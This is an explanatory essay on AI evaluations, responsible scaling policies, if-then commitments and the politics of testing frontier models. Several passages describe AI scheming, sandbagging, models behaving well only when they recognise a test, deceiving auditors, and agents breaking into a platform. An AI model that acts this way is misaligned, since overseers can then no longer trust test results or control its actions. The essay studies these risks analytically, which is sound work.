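# AI Evaluations as Political Common Ground, and the Charge That Waiting for Evidence Delays Precaution

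## What AI evaluations are and who disagrees about AI policy

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence model can do or tends to do. Developers, governments and independent testers run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and on agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little human help. Many evaluations measure ordinary skills such as mathematics or programming. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon.

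Since 2023, many AI companies, governments and people who fear an AI catastrophe have supported testing models for dangerous abilities, even though these groups disagree about most of what the law should do. Critics object that if lawmakers wait for a test to show the danger, the law may arrive after the harm. Both the agreement and the objection depend on what a test can establish and what people do with the result.

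### From test questions to a threshold

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of using AI in chemistry. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers can compare models. DualChem is Scale's first benchmark from its partnership with the US government's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On a hypothetical chemistry test with several hundred questions, a model might answer 67% correctly.

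Such a percentage depends partly on how the answers are marked. A computer can easily mark multiple-choice answers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, warns that models can often find the right option by a shortcut, which inflates the score. Open questions reveal more but are harder to mark. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one solution, in which experts write a rubric listing what a full or partial answer must contain, a language model marks the answers against it, and the testers calibrate the model's marks against those of human experts. Testers also need a baseline to interpret the score. A score of 67% is well below expert level if professional chemists get 95%, but above it if they get 60%.

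A threshold is a level of measured ability at which extra safeguards or limits should take effect. Somebody has to choose that level. Suppose a developer decided that any model scoring above 80% on a chemistry test needed stricter controls on who could use it. A model at 67% would not need them, but a successor at 85% would. Justifying a threshold of 80% rather than 70% requires not only chemistry but also what the AI Security Institute calls risk modelling, an account of how a particular ability could lead to harm in the world. If a would-be poisoner's main obstacle is getting materials rather than knowing how to use them, a high score on written questions adds less danger than it seems to.

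Written questions are also only the cheapest kind of test. The institute gives agents "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must find information hidden in a target computer system. It employs experts to probe models by hand, which is called red-teaming. It also runs uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what policymakers care about, but they are slow and the method is still unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift.

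### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, put the difference as two questions, "What can the AI do?" and "What would the AI do?"

The review's main example of a capability test is an early pilot by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tested whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. METR built four agents, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave them 12 tasks. All four found a password stored in a file system. None tricked a university student into giving up login details; one agent researched the wrong person with the same name and made an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page. METR concluded that the agents were far from being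 able to spread on their own, but this finding is about 2023 models and has little bearing on those of 2026. METR now studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, and has recently worked on ways to assess whether agents might take actions that no human intended.

That later work concerns propensity, Apollo Research's speciality. Apollo tests for scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before public release in 2024. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026. Apollo Research (2026) also announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) and setting up a team to build safety products.

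A single test can show something about both capability and propensity. In a chemistry test, the share of questions a model can answer correctly measures its capability, while its propensity shows in whether it answers the questions it recognises as dual-use, meaning useful for both harmful and peaceful ends.

Whether capability or propensity matters more depends on the danger. If the worry is misuse, a human supplies the bad intention, so evaluators mainly need to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its propensity but may leave its capability intact. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. If the worry is that a model will act against its makers, propensity matters too, and it is harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues found that models have become more likely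 to distinguish tests from real use, and a model that can do so may behave well only during tests.

Low capability scores also need caution. A low score can mean that the model is weak, that the testers did too little to draw out its abilities, or that the model performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't.

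### The government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is one of two government bodies that appear throughout the debate. It has tested models since late 2023, covering chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous action, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. In its early years, it judged that the science of evaluation was too new to certify any system as safe.

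The American counterpart, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The center tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

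### Who wants what

People who want development halted believe that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than humans. They want governments to stop companies from building one, at least until somebody knows how to control it. Safety advocates who accept conditional development share much of that concern, but would let companies continue as long as safeguards keep pace with the models.

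AI companies want to build and sell their models, and they generally prefer predictable rules to a patchwork of local ones, though they differ over how much regulation they would accept. Opponents of regulation, inside and outside the industry, expect early rules to slow innovation and make the United States lose its lead over China. They can oppose regulation without opposing testing. In May 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported having a place where people could find out whether anyone had checked a model, then added, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

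National security officials want to know what a model can do for an attacker, preferably before its release, and what rival countries' models can do. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks for the centre that closely match these interests. They cover "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assessments of adversaries' systems. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, as reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

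Critics concerned with AI's present harms want the law to address problems such as discrimination in hiring or policing and the loss of privacy. Many suspect that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from these harms. The *International AI Safety Report* gives this suspicion some support. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped all four to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, although it still covers fraud, fake intimate images and lost jobs.

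People who disagree about AI policy sometimes work together. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, but its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is better understood as a normal technology, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's 2022 blueprint for protecting people from algorithmic discrimination. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed the report. OpenAI has also asked US policymakers to increase funding for the government's testing centre.

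### Three uses of a test result

Because supporters have different aims, "support for testing" can mean several things. The mildest is that test results should inform people. METR publishes its measurements so that the public, governments and companies can make better decisions, and CAISI's agreements give officials an early look at new models. A company might then strengthen its safeguards, or an agency might repair its own systems, but neither is required to act on the results.

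A result can also trigger a safeguard agreed to in advance, an arrangement known as an if-then commitment. Before the test, a developer or a law sets the threshold and names the safeguard, and the score then determines when the safeguard applies. If the developer in the chemistry example had made such a commitment, whether to act would already have been settled by the time a model scored 85%, though people might still disagree about whether the test was any good.

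Finally, some people treat test results as proof that lawmakers must have before passing any law. This view, called evidence-first policy, holds that binding limits on AI should wait until evidence of the risk meets a high standard. It reverses the order of an if-then commitment, in which the rule exists first and takes effect only when the evidence comes in.

People can support tests that inform, or tests that trigger safeguards, without demanding proof before legislation. A safety advocate may want better tests so that a legislature can pass a conditional rule now, whereas Lutnick wanted models checked with no rule to follow. Both can campaign for the same testing centre, and in 2025 people with such different aims helped keep one open. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credits the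 centre's survival to support from both parties, industry groups and the public. Claims of consensus therefore need careful reading. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging agreement across jurisdictions that evaluations must improve, and counts 11 jurisdictions with institutes that test models. It leaves open whether the tests should be voluntary or compulsory, and much of the disagreement is about that question.

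### Precaution, the burden of proof and the evidence dilemma

The precautionary approach is the opposite of evidence-first policy. Its supporters think a plausible risk of grave harm justifies limits before anyone has proved the harm. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The modest version of the principle only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Stronger versions forbid an activity until somebody has shown it to be safe, and the case for halting AI development often resembles these.

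The strong versions change who bears the burden of proof. For new medicines, the manufacturer bears it and must run clinical trials before selling the drug. Convergence Analysis reported that many safety advocates want the same for AI, with a legal ban on releasing a model until its developer has robustly shown it is safe. Evidence-first policy leaves the burden on those who say a model is dangerous.

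Who bears the burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. If a model answers two-thirds of a set of chemistry questions, the score does not show whether it could help a novice make a weapon. The model would stay unreleased if the developer had to prove it safe, but would go on sale if a regulator had to prove it dangerous. Testers cannot yet certify that an advanced model is safe, so a strict burden on developers might block almost every such model. People who want a halt would welcome that, but nearly everyone else would object. Requiring regulators to prove danger conclusively could block almost any law, because tests before release are poor predictors of real-world harm.

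Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect, and major legislation typically takes years. Policymakers can act early on thin evidence and risk entrenching useless or harmful rules, or wait for good evidence and leave society exposed in the meantime. Such evidence is hard to get partly because nobody can fully explain why a model behaves as it does, and partly because developers know things about their training data and internal tests that outsiders do not. A government that waits for evidence is therefore often waiting for companies to share it.

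Rules written early can miss later changes in the technology. Some existing rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by giving it more computing power while it answers, which such rules may not cover. The harm from delay is clearest with open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the numbers that make the model work. If testers discover a dangerous ability after the release, a legislature can still restrict the next model, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

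## Why safety advocates supported testing

In *We're Not Ready* (October 2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, explained why he was promoting conditional limits on AI when he would have preferred a halt. He disclosed at the top that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through his spouse, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The limits he was promoting would let both companies keep building, and one reader asked whether those ties explained his conclusion. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he has since joined Anthropic, where he works on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety commitments.

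Karnofsky thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years. If it did so on roughly the path it was on in 2023, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, between 10% and 90%. Good enough computer security would take years to build, and nobody knew when researchers would learn to control such systems. If everyone had agreed with him, governments would have enforced a worldwide pause on general improvements in AI, including the chips used for the largest training runs and research into better algorithms. The pause would have ended only when developers could see how to go somewhat further at negligible risk. Another might have followed soon after, and he thought decades of this could be right.

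Karnofsky did not campaign for that pause, partly because he feared a campaign would produce something weaker. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A legislature might temporarily ban large training runs but leave chips and algorithms unrestricted, so progress would leap ahead when the ban ended. Karnofsky was unsure which partial pauses would help. He tentatively thought a US law against training models larger than the current best would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put a convincing bound on the risk. He also thought, with little confidence, that a pause by executive order would be bad if the next party in power was likely to overturn it and officials enforced it unevenly.

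Karnofsky also saw no broad coalition for the pause he wanted. Some people thought the dangers were far off or ridiculous. Some took them seriously but expected safety research to keep up, and believed that researchers needed more advanced models to do it well. Others thought the risk was real but perhaps small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Karnofsky thought all these people should be able to support a conditional pause, in which developers agree to stop if a model has a dangerous ability that they can't yet handle. People who find the danger ridiculous give up little by agreeing, since they expect no model to meet the condition. Agreeing to some conditions for a pause also doesn't rule out others, so advocates could press for stricter ones later.

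Some readers disputed Karnofsky's view of the politics. One said surveys already showed considerable public support for a strictly enforced global pause. If so, Karnofsky was settling for less than he could have had. Another doubted that public support would survive a ban on AI hardware lasting more than ten years, which would in effect dismantle the chipmaker Nvidia.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who had done much of the thinking behind conditional policies, took a similar position a few days earlier. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he guessed that a very good policy, carried out well, might cut the risk tenfold. He thought a lasting worldwide pause that included hardware would cut it further, but would be politically difficult and costly, so he did not want it to be the only option. His guess assumed that clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably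 appear before a catastrophe. He wrote that even with a tenfold cut, people could reasonably complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction were not being "responsible".

### An if-then commitment, step by step

METR, then called ARC Evals, gave the idea practical form in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. It credited Christiano with much of the content and Karnofsky with help on the framing. A responsible scaling policy states what level of AI ability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models, or making more capable ones, until those protections improve. Anthropic announced the first such policy that month. Karnofsky later used the broader term "if-then commitment", which he took from another paper.

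*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment by a visiting scholar there, works through a single commitment in detail. Its example is a model that could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon.

The commitment starts from the threat that an AI model could replace an expert adviser on making certain weapons. Someone with the right expertise could make these weapons on a modest budget, but few people have it, and fewer still would want to use it this way. Such a model would make the expertise available to anyone who could use the model. This account might be wrong. Experts disagree about how easy biological weapons are to make, and Karnofsky accepted that strict controls on materials and services such as DNA synthesis might stop even a well-advised attacker.

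Developers then have to turn the threat into a specific ability to look for, which Karnofsky called a tripwire. He imagined an attacker with a college education, no relevant experience, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model would have the ability if its advice gave that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

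The ideal test would be an uplift study in which such novices tried to make and release the weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run it, because any participant who succeeded would have released a weapon. Testers could instead set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, though this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play a future model and advise novices over chat. That would show which steps people most need help with, and testers could turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. The most common tests in 2024 were simpler still. Testers asked models, or people using them, questions about biology and chemistry.

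These simple tests are useful because they are easier than the task that matters. A model that can't answer the questions, even when skilled testers try to get the best out of it, is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but a high score doesn't show that a model would be one. Simple tests can therefore reassure people only while models do badly on them. Once a model does well, its developer has to run the slower experiments or assume that the model is dangerous.

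The threshold for action should be below the tripwire because models improve between tests. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic was to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power used in training with how efficiently the model learns from it. The company aimed for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase, so that a model would trigger the safeguards before it had the ability Anthropic was worried about.

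Karnofsky's example requires two safeguards once a model has the tripwire ability. The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting weapons advice from it, which a red team can test by trying to get that advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

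If a developer can't provide these safeguards, it should not release the model or even store it. In practice it would probably have to pause development earlier, when tests first suggested that the tripwire was near. METR was slightly less strict about storage, saying that a developer without good enough security should protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

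Companies that paused might fall behind less careful rivals, so METR suggested that a policy could include an exception. A developer could continue if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. The exception addresses the worry about rivals, but it weakens the promise to pause when competition is fiercest, which is when a company would be most tempted to break it.

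### Why the approach was "worldview-agnostic"

In 2024 many executives, academics and politicians were calling for "evidence-based" AI policy, and many of them doubted that AI would ever cause a catastrophe. An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that if-then commitments already met this demand, because restrictions would begin only when there was evidence of a dangerous ability. Until then, companies could continue development without restriction as long as they had a plan and tested regularly, so that protections would be ready if they were needed. The article called this approach "worldview-agnostic" because people could accept it without agreeing on whether or when such abilities would arrive.

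The article also distinguished three views on enforcement. Some people wanted the commitments to stay voluntary. Others wanted governments to require companies to write and keep commitments, without dictating their content. A third group wanted governments to write the commitments. Transformer favoured the second approach. It argued that companies under competitive pressure would ignore voluntary promises, and that a legislature that waited for a model to cross a tripwire might need another 24 months to pass a law. But it also argued that nobody yet knew enough about dangerous abilities, or how to test for them, to put specific thresholds into law.

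The approach assumes that tests will detect danger in time, whenever it arises. METR wrote that developers should expect to stop when they see dangerous abilities only "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate". People who expect advanced models to deceive their testers have little reason to assume such accuracy. One early reader, whose comment appears with the original text in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), objected that the commitments would depend on which risks developers noticed. Karnofsky conceded in his Carnegie Endowment primer that the framework would probably never be cautious enough for some people who thought the risks huge and imminent. He noted that others, at the opposite extreme, thought it would never be useful to weigh a technology's costs and benefits in advance.

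### Persuading officials and preparing for law

Safety advocates also hoped that testing would change what governments were willing and able to do. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. A theory of change explains how an organisation's work should lead to the results it wants. Apollo wanted to reduce catastrophic risk, most directly by finding dangerous or misaligned models before their release. Audits would be worthwhile even if they caught only some of these models, because that would still lower the risk.

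Apollo expected tests to help safety researchers too. Without good tests, a company might not discover that its method of controlling a model had failed until it had released the model and caused an accident. Testing would let researchers see a method fail under safer conditions and try another. Audits might also delay some models and give researchers more time.

The political part of the theory relied on demonstrations. A policymaker may not know how to judge an abstract argument about misaligned AI. Apollo thought that officials and the public would find it more convincing to see a model hack better than any human or manipulate its users out of money. Such demonstrations might persuade governments to require safety measures or slow AI development. A sceptic could reasonably accept the same tests, expecting them to show that the fears were exaggerated. Safety advocates who promoted demonstrations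 were counting on the results to support them.

Apollo Research also listed ways auditing could do harm. Companies might use audits to make unsafe models look safe, or do less safety work because they expected auditors to catch any problems. Developers might train models to pass the tests, and even without that training, the models that passed might be those best at deceiving testers. An auditor that depended on a handful of AI companies for its income might be reluctant to upset them, a problem Apollo compared with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Apollo thought regulators, rather than companies, should choose the auditors.

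Apollo's theory assumed that the law would require independent, external audits and action when the results were worrying. Without the first requirement, companies could shop for the cheapest and most lenient auditor. Without the second, Apollo wrote, there was "not much point in doing audits". In 2023 neither requirement was in place, and a company could ignore an auditor's advice.

The theory has a weak point, because audits need laws to make their results count, and Apollo hoped that those results would help bring about the laws. In the meantime, auditors had to work with companies voluntarily and hope that their findings persuaded somebody with the power to act. If they didn't, there would be plenty of testing but no obligation to respond to it. An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligent AI, later attacked the theory on these grounds in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes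 are bad*, arguing that the necessary regulation did not exist and that testing drew effort away from creating it. One reader pointed to newer laws in Europe and several American states.

Some people who doubted the tests also supported binding consequences. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that testers could not yet justify many of the assumptions behind evaluations, including that they had thought of every important threat. But if governments were going to base regulation on evaluations anyway, Barnett and Thiergart wanted the rules to halt development when the results showed unacceptable danger.

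Advocates also hoped that voluntary testing would give lawmakers methods to build on. Karnofsky thought that good AI regulation would be very hard to design, and wanted somebody to make a first attempt and learn from the mistakes. METR described company policies as "practice" for later rules. Developers would find out which tests were practical, and outsiders would criticise the results. By the time a government wrote a law, it could hire people with experience. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky sketched a possible timetable, starting with one or two years of voluntary commitments. Formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might be possible as early as 2026, about two years after he wrote. He warned that if dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, the methods might not be ready.

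Finally, advocates hoped that testing would create common knowledge about risk. If a model was becoming dangerous, the company's testers, its competitors and the government would all know it, and would know that the others knew. Competitors who share that understanding can agree to act more easily than those who each have only private suspicions. Karnofsky, looking back in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), named consensus and common knowledge as one of the original goals, but Anthropic conceded in its own *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that using thresholds to create more consensus "did not play out in practice".

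### The 2023 dispute over the middle ground

Some of the strongest opposition to responsible scaling in 2023 came from people who feared AI as much as Karnofsky did. In the original text, preserved in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, METR called the policies "a pragmatic middle ground" between those who wanted a moratorium and those who thought it too early to worry. People who wanted a moratorium thought this description made their position seem extreme and encouraged politicians to seek something more moderate.

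Connor Leahy and Gabe made the objection most bitterly in *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy* (2023). Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture and had publicly opposed building more powerful models. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but talked much more in public about responsible scaling. As a result, Leahy and Gabe said, they had often been told that they were a minority even among safety advocates, and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the company's policy to present a moratorium as the extreme option. They called the advocates' silence lying, and wanted organisations such as ARC and Open Philanthropy to declare publicly that progress should stop.

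Several readers thought the accusation of lying went too far. One observed that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, without deceiving anyone, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another asked whether most people at these organisations really believed what Leahy and Gabe wanted them to announce. Nobody could fairly accuse Karnofsky and Christiano of lying after that October, since both had said publicly that a global pause would reduce the risk further. But even when advocates are open about their preference, campaigning for a compromise may still make the preferred policy harder to get.

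Supporters of responsible scaling thought it would make a pause easier to get. Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) welcomed the campaign for a pause but complained that it had no coherent policy, and argued that responsible scaling offered a concrete first step. Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its responsible scaling policy.

On 26 October, METR revised its text, replacing "a pragmatic middle ground" with "broad appeal" and adding that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". METR explained in a note that readers had worried it would seem to consider conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate global pause, if the world could achieve one. METR also weakened its claim that adopting a policy should be a reliable signal that a developer "will in fact" recognise danger and respond. In the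 revised text, adoption should "ideally" be a signal of how likely the developer is to do so.

Karnofsky published his own reply the next day. He acknowledged that governments might treat company policies as sufficient and do nothing more, or copy them into law. He thought regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies imposed on themselves. If there was strong political support for going further than the companies wanted, he expected their policies to serve as "a minimum for regulation". If there wasn't, he thought an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be much better than nothing. He concluded that the risk was fairly low and worth taking.

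This reply is persuasive if political support depends mainly on things that safety advocates don't control, such as accidents or public opinion. In that case, company policies would do some good whether support was strong or weak. Leahy and Gabe believed that the advocates themselves influenced what politicians considered reasonable. If they were right, each respected expert who recommended responsible scaling made strong support for a halt a little less likely, and the minimum might be all that anyone got.

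## Why AI companies supported testing

Anthropic, whose safety policy was at the centre of the 2023 dispute, gave the fullest early account of why a developer would want outsiders to test its models. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argued that company policies, including Anthropic's own, were insufficient because each relied on decisions by a single private firm. Anthropic expected the law to eventually require some form of outside testing before a company could release a model widely.

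### The reasons companies gave

Anthropic's first reason for supporting testing was to build public trust. People have little cause to believe a safety test run by the company selling the product, and Anthropic pointed out that food, medicines, cars and aircraft all have testing regimes. It also wanted common standards, so that governments could recognise one another's tests. Finally, it wanted early warning of misuse. The company said that if a test showed a model could meaningfully speed up work on a biological weapon, it might remove that ability from the widely available version, or offer it only to customers whose identity it had checked.

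The essay proposed testing in two stages. Every large developer would first run a fast, automated test, designed to miss as few dangers as possible even if it raised false alarms. Only models that this test flagged would go on to a slower one, probably run by human experts. Anthropic worried that an easy test that measured safety badly would achieve nothing, and that an accurate test that was hard to run would favour the companies with the most money.

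Anthropic also thought that a major accident would lead to "knee-jerk" regulation that was stifling and ineffective. A company that expects to be regulated either way has good reason to help design the rules before an accident happens.

Testing also offered companies an alternative to rules based on a model's size. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* pointed out that under an if-then policy, a developer bears the cost of safeguards only once a model is capable enough to warrant them. Many rules instead depend on the computing power used in training, often with a cut-off of 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year fell below this cut-off, including some frontier models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to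 better algorithms. He also said that because the rules relied on the cut-off, they did not cover that year's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform.

OpenAI's stated reasons in 2026 had more to do with its competitors. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, which it said came at a "real competitive cost". It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarised the argument that common standards would let a developer be careful without falling behind rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also supported giving independent evaluators access to models, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People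 More*.

Other large developers also supported testing, though in less detail. Google DeepMind had its own safety framework by mid-2024, and at a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies each promised to publish one. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* used eight case studies from other fields to recommend how policymakers could improve AI testing.

### What Anthropic resisted in California

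These reasons may be sincere, but testing also cost companies less than most of the alternatives. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, called evaluations "relatively inoffensive" because they seem scientifically neutral and place little burden on industry as long as the requirements stay modest. Anthropic's own language fits this. The company advocated a "minimal viable policy", arguing that regulations are hard to remove once passed, and its *Charting a path to AI accountability* called for auditors who could do "robust but lightweight" assessments. But the same document also called for a legal requirement that every advanced system undergo outside red-teaming before release, which is more than a company would ask for if it only wanted to keep costs down.

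SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, showed more precisely what Anthropic would accept. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write safety plans with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. A new state agency would help define what counted as good enough, and the state could sue for large penalties over an inadequate plan even if nobody had been harmed.

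Anthropic (2024) responded on 23 July with a letter to the chair of the Assembly committee considering the bill. It agreed that developers should have to publish safety plans, but wanted the state to have no say over their contents. It asked legislators to drop the new agency, to give companies 15 days to report safety incidents instead of 72 hours, and to expect less precision and reproducibility from companies' tests. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm only if a company had failed to produce or follow a plan, had made materially false statements about it, or was creating an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a plan that fell short of best practice contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

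Anthropic argued against broader enforcement on the grounds that nobody yet knew what worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy, and the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". In its view, a state agency that had never built such models could easily require the wrong things. Anthropic also expected its version to appeal to people who doubted the risk, since they could choose, at their own peril, not to guard against a catastrophe they didn't believe in.

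The letter is hard to reconcile with some of Anthropic's other claims. Anthropic conceded that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and thought models would probably soon be capable of causing such harm. Liability does create an incentive, but it works best when the company will survive the disaster and can pay for the damage, so it is weakest for the largest catastrophes. No company could compensate for millions of deaths. The exception for imminent risks would help only if the state learned of a danger in time, but Anthropic wanted to abolish the agency best placed to notice one.

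The letter also gives some reason to doubt that companies prefer testing because it costs less than liability. In it, Anthropic offered to accept more liability in exchange for less supervision. It opposed letting a regulator judge its safety plan inadequate and penalise the company before anything had gone wrong.

Wiener amended the bill and told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. In a letter that August, Anthropic (2024) acknowledged that the bill now allowed much less enforcement before harm occurred, but still objected that the attorney general could seek a court order at that stage. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later, Anthropic endorsed its successor, SB 53, praising it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the earlier bill.

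This record supports the view that Anthropic wanted companies to test and report, but wanted to keep the decision about what to do with the results. If a company backed a law letting officials block its own models, and kept backing it once it had a realistic chance of passing, that would be strong evidence against this view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the first step in November 2026 when he proposed letting a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

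### Access and publicity

Developers also keep considerable power over voluntary tests because they decide who gets access to a model, when, and on what terms. METR's chief executive has said that METR did its early work for companies under nondisclosure agreements, without formal permission to alert anyone to a worrying result.

By 2026 METR had much deeper access, but Anthropic still limited what it could publish. That November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. But METR disclosed that some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential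 RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. Anthropic may have had good commercial or security reasons, but readers still can't check one of the most important parts of the argument.

Companies would weaken this objection if they let evaluators choose what to examine and publish their conclusions without permission. Some in the industry have moved in that direction. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to give outside experts the same access as employees.

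Leicht noted that companies also benefit from alarming test results because they advertise a powerful model. Evaluators who find that a model can scheme or help with a sophisticated cyberattack also show that it can plan or write very good code. Such findings attract journalists and impress people in the industry. Developers can encourage them by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in the reports they publish with new models. Leicht thought this put pressure on evaluators to look for dramatic capabilities. Results about propensity, or how often a model misbehaves, make poorer headlines because a rate of 1% gets almost as much attention as a rate of 50%.

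It is hard to tell how much publicity matters to the companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and published Amodei's essay on the dangers of moving too fast 11 days later. Such a warning can make investors think the company's technology is valuable, but it can also frighten them, and the timing doesn't show which effect Anthropic expected. Publicity also explains what companies publish better than it explains why they test, since a result that nobody outside the company sees can't advertise anything.

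Unflattering results are better evidence against Leicht's explanation. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that only 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July had gone to safety work. That figure doesn't make the company look powerful or especially careful.

### Who chooses the measure

Anthropic released the 6% figure in a proposal for measuring the pace of AI development. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes the proposal's three measures: how much AI research Claude does, how well the company monitors its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and contributing to more than 90% of it. The monitoring systems had blocked about one in every 47,000 agent decisions.

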